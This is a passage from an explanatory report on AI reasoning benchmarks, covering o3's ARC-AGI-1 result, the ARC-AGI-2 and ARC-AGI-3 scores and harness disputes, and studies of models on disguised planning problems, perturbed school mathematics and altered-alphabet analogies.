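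François Chollet speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps with a second model judging which ones to pursue. On the semi-private puzzles, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both levels of computing (33.5 million divided by 600 samples, and 5.7 billion divided by 102,400), so the larger run made more attempts without making each one longer. This is consistent with a guided search inside each attempt, but also with many separate attempts and some way of choosing between their answers.

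### Training on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training puzzles, about 300, but did not give details. The benchmark's rules allowed this. Chollet assumed in 2019 that solvers would have access to all 400 training puzzles, which he provided partly so that developers could teach a system the core knowledge. The test puzzles follow different rules, so a solver could not pass by remembering the training answers.

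Practice on similar puzzles also does not seem to be enough to explain the score. Contestants in 2024 trained their models on far more of them, and Chollet and colleagues mention one collection with 400,000 extra puzzles. The team MindsAI trained on artificial puzzles and the public evaluation set, and also used test-time training, but reached only 55.5%. However, these contestants could spend only about $10 on computing per entry and used much smaller models, and practice might help a larger model more.

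ARC Prize had not tested the same model without ARC training when it announced the result, so it is unclear how much of the 75.7% came from practice. This also matters for the comparison with people. Chollet had complained to Patel that language models needed millions of practice puzzles, while a five-year-old could solve more than half without having seen any.

In a 2024 talk summarized in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, Chollet argued that much of the models' apparent progress came from superficial fixes by human annotators. Fixes to particular answers cannot explain o3's score on the semi-private set, because annotators had never seen those puzzles. The puzzles could still have leaked, since OpenAI's systems had received them when ARC Prize scored earlier models. The o3 preview scored about seven points lower on this set than on the public one, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's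 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown similar gaps, so the gap may only mean that the semi-private puzzles are harder.

### The released model

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the model differed from the one tested in December. ARC Prize listed differences in the model itself, its ability to accept images, and its computing limits. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to The Decoder.

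The o3 that OpenAI sold was much worse at ARC puzzles than the preview it announced in December, and outsiders could not repeat the test on the preview. The December score applies only to the preview, but it doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on puzzles OpenAI had not chosen. OpenAI changed several things between the two models, so the drop in score doesn't show how much training on ARC puzzles had helped the preview.

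*PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models released since o3's result have brought ARC-AGI-1 close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to distinguish between good systems. *PotARCin* and *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) both investigate the separate question of whether those models have learned the rules the puzzles are meant to teach.

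### The amount of computing

Chollet's theory is about efficiency, but the formula in his 2019 paper measures how efficiently a system uses information and ignores computing. A system that learns a rule from three examples gets the same credit whether it thinks for a second or a year, so one that makes 1,024 attempts at a simple puzzle can still count as efficient. Chollet wrote that researchers could add efficiency in computing, time and energy to the definition, but he left them out because he thought information mattered most for progress in AI at the time.

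By late 2024, Chollet had shifted his emphasis to computing budgets. He and his colleagues wrote that any method based on search can score higher with more computing, so a score means little unless the budget is known. They estimated that Greenblatt's method could reach 85% if it generated and tested about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. By that reasoning, o3's 87.5% would not have been very impressive on its own.

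The 75.7% score is better evidence than the higher one because it took only six samples per puzzle. Using 172 times as much computing added less than twelve points, so most of the improvement over GPT-4o did not depend on the larger budget. The six samples still used more than 300,000 tokens and cost $26 per puzzle, about five times as much as paying a person to solve it.

Chollet predicted that costs would fall quickly, and for weaker systems they soon did. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% at about five cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro had cost about $11 per puzzle for a comparable result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Comparing two ARC scores therefore requires knowing the cost of each.

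### Shortcuts and the meaning of a pass

The most serious problem with ARC-AGI-1 is that a program could solve many of its puzzles by trying combinations of simple operations, without anything that most people would call understanding. When Chollet and colleagues looked back at the 2020 contest, they found that the teams had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, all using some kind of brute-force search. They concluded that a large part of the benchmark did not usefully measure progress toward AGI.

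Suppose brute force can also solve 49% of the semi-private puzzles. Even if o3 solved all of those, it must have solved at least 27 of the other 51 to score 75.7%, and about 38 of them to score 87.5%. So easy puzzles alone cannot explain the result, though it is less dramatic than a rise from 5% suggests.

Newer contest programs make even this less impressive. By December 2024, a large combination of them could score 81% on the private puzzles with little computing power, more than o3 scored with six samples. Many people had spent years designing these programs for ARC, and under Chollet's definition, what they built in counts as prior knowledge. Although OpenAI's model had practiced on ARC puzzles, it was built for general use, so its similar score is better evidence of flexibility. But the contest programs show that a system can score high on hidden ARC puzzles without being able to do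 much else.

In 2019 Chollet thought that if a system matched people on ARC, users would be able to teach it a wide range of tasks by showing it a handful of examples. He warned that this was highly speculative and might fail if ARC turned out to have shortcuts. He also listed, as a weakness of ARC, the lack of evidence that its scores predict success at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, raises the same concern, that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

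If that concern is right and ARC measures only aptitude for grid puzzles, then GPT-4o's 5% and o3's 87.5% were both weak evidence about how close language models were to general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues had taken the low scores of 2020 to early 2024 as a sign that progress toward AGI had stalled. Whether or not that interpretation was right, o3's result is strong evidence against the narrower claim that no system built on a language model could work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

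## What happened when the ARC puzzles were made harder and then interactive?

ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and a set of small video games, ARC-AGI-3, a year later. On ARC-AGI-2, the best models' scores rose from 3% to above 90% in about fourteen months. On ARC-AGI-3, they rose from below 1% to either 62.7% or 99.9% in less than six months. The same model earned both scores, and people disagree about which to use.

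### Harder grids

Chollet and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, partly because brute-force programs could solve so many of the first benchmark's puzzles. Another reason, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), was that contestants in four contests had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles and could learn a little about the puzzles from each score.

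The format stayed the same, but many of the new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored objects, and fit each object into the hole that matches its shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work through all the others before placing the last one. Combining rules makes blind search much harder. A program that chooses from 100 basic operations has 100 one-step rules to try, but 100 million four-step rules.

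ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in person, and every puzzle it kept for evaluation had at least two solvers. Overall, the testers solved 66% of the test grids they attempted and took 2.7 minutes on average. Their jobs and experience with mathematics or programming did not clearly predict how well they did.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
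| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% | ARC Prize's own test |
| 2025 | Contest winner, a team from Nvidia | 24% | ARC Prize's contest |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize's results page |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize's results page |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | ARC Prize's results page |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's results page |

None of these scores comes from a company's own announcement. Chollet had predicted that o3 would score below 30%, and the released version scored well below that. Chollet and colleagues say a score under 5% is usually meaningless, because a program can solve a few puzzles by chance.

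The 2026 scores are well above those of ARC Prize's average tester, but it is less certain that the models achieved them through general reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper on the third benchmark, explains how practice could produce the same scores. A developer can have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, most of the hidden test puzzles will resemble something the model has practiced. ARC Prize believes this has happened with both grid benchmarks, perhaps by accident.

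The paper's evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" although the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which color. This strongly suggests that Gemini had seen ARC data in training, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. It does not show how much practice raised the score. Nvidia's result in the contest suggests that practice can help a lot. Its team trained a small model on artificial puzzles, added test-time training, and scored eight times as high as o3.

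The paper also reports that, as of March 2026, the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. That supports Chollet's claim that scale alone was not enough.

### A game without instructions

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-3 as the first major format change since 2019. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colors. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move, or click a cell, though most games allow only some of these actions. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help.

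Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The prompt for AI models only says that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to send a move.

A hypothetical game opens on a maze with a white square, an orange cross and a striped block. The first key moves the square up. When the square touches the cross, the block turns 90 degrees. After some wandering, the player discovers that the square can pass through the block when its stripes are vertical, and that the level ends on the other side. The next level has two crosses and two blocks, and a later one adds something that chases the square.

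The first level of an ARC-AGI-3 game is easy and shows the player how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Like the grid puzzles, the games require only core knowledge, which here includes simple physics such as gravity. They avoid even conventions like green for "go".

The developers also tried to stop players from winning by luck or by remembering another game. Random play was supposed to win any level after the first no more than once in 10,000 tries. If one short program could solve two games, the developers treated them as too similar. ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games and kept 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. It made these 110 games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules, so that practice on the public games would help less.

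### How the score works

The score compares how many actions an AI takes with how many a person takes. Suppose a person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI finishes it in *a*. In the version ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the AI earned

level score = min(1, *h* / *a*)²

If *h* is 10, an AI that also takes 10 actions scores 1. With 20 actions it scores (10/20)² = 0.25, and with 100 it scores 0.01. It scores nothing for a level it does not finish. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trying everything until something works. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for any length of time between them.

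To save money, ARC Prize stops the AI after about five times the human number of actions, so the run with 100 actions would end at about 50 and score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 5. An AI might play an invented game like this:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
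| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game's score is 5.17 / 15, or 34%, although the AI won four of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that an AI won 62.7% of the games. An AI that won every level of every game but always took 26% more actions than the human baseline would score (1/1.26)², or about 63%. An AI that matched the baseline in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest would score the same. Alberto overlooks this in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* when he writes that a model with 7.8% solves fewer than one game in ten. A model could in principle get 7.8% by winning every level with about 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline.

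A score near 100% does show how many games the AI won. Players must finish the levels in order, so an AI that gets stuck on any level also misses the last one, which has the most weight. In a game with five levels, getting stuck loses the AI at least a third of the game's score, which lowers the average over 55 games by at least 0.6 percentage points, so an AI that scores 99.9% must have finished every game.

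### The human baseline

The human baseline does not come from typical players. At launch, *h* came from the second best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the upper median of everyone who finished a level, ranked by number of actions, such as the third of four or five people. This baseline is easier for an AI to match, but it still excludes everyone who gave up before finishing the level.

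ARC Prize also began giving some extra credit for beating the baseline. The revised formula counts an AI as up to 1.15 times as efficient as the person, which can make up for slower levels in the same game. An AI still cannot score above 100% or get full marks for a game it has not finished.

No model reached 1% in either version of the paper, though the launch scores changed a little between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.25% to 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 from 0.26% to 0.20%. The best score at launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37%.

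When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. An average person would score much less than 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scores 48%, although Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is plausible because many people do not finish a game, and those who take twice as many actions as the baseline get only a quarter of the credit.

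### From below 1% to 30%

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 recordings of two of the first models tested, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed correctly what an action did nearby, then built a false theory of the whole game around it. They also gave up correct ideas or held on to wrong ones.

The models' trouble did not seem to come from reading the screen. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Their harness let Opus 4.6 write Python code to search its record of the game. With it, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another.

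ARC Prize concluded that hand-built harnesses do not carry over to new games, but the evidence is less clear. If the researchers built the harness around three other games, as ARC Prize says, then it carried over to one new game but not to the other. ARC Prize decided to test models for its official leaderboard without special harnesses, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the engineers'.

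Scores rose sharply in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people. It also translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before.

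ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

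One would expect those results if Opus 5 had practiced on this type of game, though Ning cannot tell what data Anthropic used. They come from one person's benchmark, and different games might have given a different result. They are still a reason not to treat the whole jump on ARC-AGI-3, from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30% for Opus 5, as a gain in general reasoning.

### Astra's two scores

On July 29, OpenAI objected that the official test put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. After each action, the test discarded the model's reasoning and kept only its reply, so the model had to choose each move without the reasoning behind its earlier ones.

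OpenAI retested the model with two settings from its developer interface (API). One, retained reasoning, keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarizes the older parts of a long conversation, which the official test cut off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI said this beat Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI ran its own test on the easier public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones, so the scores do not show which model was better.

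Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument about the settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that the company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, if reports state the settings and the cost. He admits this could make it harder to compare companies fairly.

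When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs (rounded here) at different levels of reasoning effort:

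| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper, because Astra needed fewer moves and OpenAI charges for the text the model processes on every move. The run that scored 99.9% still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize had paid human testers roughly $20 per game. The ARC-AGI-3 score does not include cost, just as Chollet's 2019 formula does not include computing.

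### Which score counts?

Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the lower score deserves more attention. The Standard harness is the same for every model, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports, including one from Constantin's own outlet, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Constantin also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning off, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

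This shows that memory mattered a great deal. It also suggests that the adapter helped more by giving Astra a better record of the game so far than by preserving long chains of thought. With a good record, the model has less to work out again on each move.

But the title of Constantin's article goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kinds of settings in OpenAI's July test and reached only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. The adapter cannot work out the rules of a game, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from improvements in the model.

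The adapter also seems to meet the conditions that Chollet set in July, before Astra's release. Its features are general, and unlike the Duke harness, it was not designed around particular games. ARC Prize's paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside companies' own products, as chain-of-thought reasoning had. Human players also remember earlier moves, so a test that removes the AI's memory is a poor comparison with people.

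The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing Astra with Sol or Opus 5, while the 99.9% score is better for judging whether an AI system can learn these games as efficiently as a person. The paper defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching human efficiency on average over private games the AI has never seen. Astra essentially did that with the adapter but fell well short without it, although 62.7% is still higher than OpenAI's estimate for an average human tester.

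ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Unlike the score, this percentage doesn't depend on how many fewer actions Astra used or give later levels more weight. The 96% figure probably describes the adapter run, because an AI that used fewer actions than the median person on that many levels would usually score far above 62.7%.

On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "a meaningful step change". According to Constantin, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score in declaring the start of the AGI era, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Constantin also says that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize's figures come from its own tests, and its results page still listed GPT-6 at 99.95% in November.

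### Astra's notes on the rules

ARC Prize also examined how Astra played and found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. For the imaginary maze above, such a note might read "touch cross → block turns 90°; stripes vertical → can pass".

A system that only matched patterns would have no rule to carry from the second level to the fifth, where the layout is different. Astra's results are therefore strong evidence that it was not just matching patterns in these games, even if it had practiced on similar ones. Astra's use of symbols also fits Marcus's older argument that reasoning needs them, although Astra wrote its own rules rather than running ones supplied by programmers.

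The notes are weaker evidence than the wins, because a model can write down a rule and then ignore it. Researchers could test whether Astra relies on its notes by secretly changing one of the rules in them halfway through a game. If Astra then followed the false rule, the notes would be guiding its play.

### Later models and the 2026 contest

Other companies caught up within about two months. ARC Prize's results page gives these scores for ARC-AGI-3:

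| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The games test something that the grid puzzles do not. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are only about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% on the games and Inkling 2 Small scored less than 3%. Different harnesses may explain part of this gap, but retained reasoning and compaction only roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 28 times as high as Inkling 2 Small. Either Sonnet 5.5 is much better at exploring and planning, or it has had much more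 practice at games.

The annual contest, which requires winners to publish their programs, offers $2 million across separate tracks for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won a small preview contest in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. Its program used no language model and mostly searched for actions that changed the screen. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest's first milestone round, which ended on June 30. This time its entry, "The Duck", used a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code, much like the Duke harness.

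## Do models still succeed when a familiar puzzle is altered or enlarged?

ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles secret so that models won't have seen them before. Other researchers take a puzzle that models already solve, change its wording or size without changing its logic, and check whether models still do as well. In 2024, even the best models did much worse on many of the changed puzzles. By 2026, the best model in one large planning test solved only about 6% fewer problems when they were disguised. There is much less evidence on how current models do on the other altered puzzles.

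### How to change a puzzle but keep its logic

Suppose block A is on block B, and B and block C are on a table. The goal is to have B on C. The solver can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Here is the shortest plan, next to the same plan in a disguise invented for this example:

| Ordinary words | Disguised words |
|---|---|
| Start: A is on B | Start: A admires B |
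| Goal: B is on C | Goal: B admires C |
| Unstack A from B | Tickle A from B |
| Put A down | Forgive A |
| Pick B up | Invite B |
| Stack B on C | Bury B in C |

The disguised prompt would also give the rules, for example that you can only invite something that nothing admires. A solver that follows the rules can find the same four steps in either version, but the disguised wording doesn't help one that relies on what people usually write about blocks.

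A lower score on the disguised version is evidence that a model used the familiar meanings of the words, but it doesn't show that the model used nothing else. People would probably also find tickling and forgiving harder to keep track of, so comparing models with people requires human scores on both versions.

Researchers can also keep the puzzle's wording and add more blocks, which gives the solver more chances to make a mistake. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 96% of four-step plans but only 67% of forty-step plans. A falling score is therefore evidence of a deeper problem only if it falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict.

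### Block stacking before and after reasoning models

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues have tested language models on block stacking since 2022. They argued that the models worked by "approximate retrieval", which is close to what other skeptics call pattern matching, and so could not plan reliably. *PlanBench* (2022) made their tests available to other researchers to track progress. In early tests reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the language models GPT-3 and BLOOM solved no problems with five blocks, while people in a preliminary test solved 78% of the planning problems.

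Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave newer models 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. They also gave them a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which misleading English words replace the usual ones. These are the scores when the prompt included no solved example:

| Model | Ordinary words | Disguised words |
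|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini, a small reasoning model | 57% | 19% |
| o1-preview, a larger reasoning model | 98% | 53% |

A solved example helped the standard models a little on the disguised problems, but none reached 5%. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a dictionary from the disguised words to the ordinary ones. GPT-4 could then have translated each problem, solved it, and translated the plan back, but it solved only 10%. It could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, and language models are good at translation, so its main difficulty seems to have been combining translation with solving.

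OpenAI had released o1-preview a week earlier, and it did far better than any standard model on both versions. Valmeekam and colleagues made a new disguise from random strings in case the model's training data contained the published one, and o1-preview's score fell to 37%. They had also changed the prompt format, so the drop does not show that o1-preview had memorized the old disguise. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap on package-delivery problems, where o1-preview solved 94% in ordinary words and 52% in disguise.

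o1-preview also struggled with larger problems. It solved only 24% of 110 problems that were described in ordinary words, had 6 to 20 blocks and needed 20 to 40 steps. Making errors at the same rate per step as on the small problems cannot explain so low a score. Even if all the small problems had taken just two steps, that rate would have given it 64% on forty-step problems. However, Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI was limiting how long o1-preview could reason about each problem, which could have lowered its score.

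They also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It correctly labeled 27 unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. A model that searched through the possible plans would have found that none worked.

### Disguised planning problems in 2025 and 2026

These scores no longer describe the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and later updated it with 2026 models. They generated 360 new problems of eight types, including block stacking, elevator control and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The largest block problems had 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

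| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, doesn't use the meanings of words, so disguising them doesn't affect its results. The table shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve hundreds of hard planning problems without familiar words. It doesn't show that Gemini is the better planner in general, because Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per problem on ordinary hardware and might have solved more with extra time.

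Gemini's reasoning consistently identified the puzzle behind the random strings for four of the eight types of problem and never for the other four. In one case, it noted that the rules described pushing boxes on a grid. The disguise lowered Gemini's score by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 on the types it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. If contamination had let Gemini solve the problems by recalling known puzzles, the disguise should have hurt it more on the types it did not identify.

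The disguise still made the problems harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, also needed many tokens, usually 15,000 to 20,000, to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem. This suggests that reasoning models can work out what the strange words mean if they have enough tokens.

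Results for other recent systems vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, with no extra software, solved an average of about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse without help, but solved every problem in three of the datasets with the help of the researchers' agents. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models solved none of the problems in two disguised versions of block stacking when they planned directly. It also reports that Qwen3-32B, the model inside its own planning system, needed a larger reasoning budget when the replacement words were misleading.

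Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the terms in block-stacking problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original terms to 40% when every term was renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. The optimal plans stayed the same, so the new vocabulary must have caused the decline. Some of the decline could come from mistakes in writing the new terms rather than from bad reasoning about the blocks.

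### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) used the same method on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in the prompt.

In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which makes the answer $24. A third version also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which makes the answer $18.

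The researchers also added details that sound relevant but should not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
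|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models probably match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, so it cannot have depended much on remembering the original answers. Other researchers objected to the statistical test behind the smaller models' declines because it treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the declines are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. Most models scored lower on the altered questions, but they all answered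 the same 100 questions, so their results are not independent.

The irrelevant details are much better evidence, because they lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. Some of its mistakes were obvious. For example, when a question gave today's prices and mentioned that they had been 10% lower the year before, it calculated the bill at last year's prices.

Other questions are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and 2 muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably assume that the person asking mentioned it for a reason. Schoolchildren may also feel they have to use every number in a question. Researchers would need to give students the same questions to find out how much of the drop is specific to language models.

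The two extra conditions cut the small models' scores by about half but barely affected o1-preview. So the first reasoning models had already overcome much of the problem with longer questions in 2024. Because o1-preview is now two years old, its score of 77.4% is not a good estimate of how often current models would ignore irrelevant details like the small kiwis.

### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

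Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave GPT-3 abstract problems in early 2022 and was surprised by how many it solved. He was not trying to show that models fail. Heaven reports that Webb and his colleagues made new tests whose answers GPT-3 could not have seen. For example, they turned Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, into grids of numbers. GPT-3 did better than a group of undergraduates on some of their tests.

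GPT-3 did much worse on a task about moving gumballs between two bowls with a cardboard tube and other objects, though Webb said children find it easy. Melanie Mitchell thought the study was well done, but objected that turning the pictures into numbers removes the visual part of the problem. That is a good reason not to compare GPT-3's score with a person's score on the original Raven's test, but a weaker reason to doubt that GPT-3 could find abstract patterns, since it still had to find them in the numbers.

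The main dispute was over Webb's letter-string problems. A simple one is "If a b c changes to a b d, what does r s t change to?" The answer is r s u, because the last letter moves forward by one. *Response* (2023) argued that GPT-3 might be reciting familiar sequences. It tested GPT-3 and people on altered versions, such as ones with larger gaps between the letters, and concluded that the evidence might not support Webb's claim.

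Martha Lewis and Mitchell went further and changed the alphabet. Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet with b and u swapped, so that it starts "a u c d" and has "r s t b v" near the end. Now r s t should change to r s b. A model that answers r s u has used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell also tried alphabets made of symbols, which have no familiar order.

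A model that gets such a problem wrong may not have found the rule, or it may have found the rule and then lost track of the order of the unfamiliar alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell's study of people and several GPT models, therefore checked separately whether the models could use the new alphabets. If a model passes these checks but fails the analogies, the alphabet is less likely to be the cause. It could still be the cause, because an analogy can require several steps through the alphabet, and a model that passes a simple check could make a mistake in one of them.

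In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to two critiques based on altered alphabets, saying the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve the altered problems. Even if a newer model succeeds, GPT-3, the model in Webb's original study, may still have relied on familiar sequences.

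The two sides also asked different questions. Webb asked whether the ability could appear at all in a system trained to predict text, and a model that succeeds under suitable conditions shows that it can. Lewis and Mitchell asked whether the ability was as robust as a person's, which depends on how much performance falls when conditions change. A model could have the ability and still be much less robust than a person.

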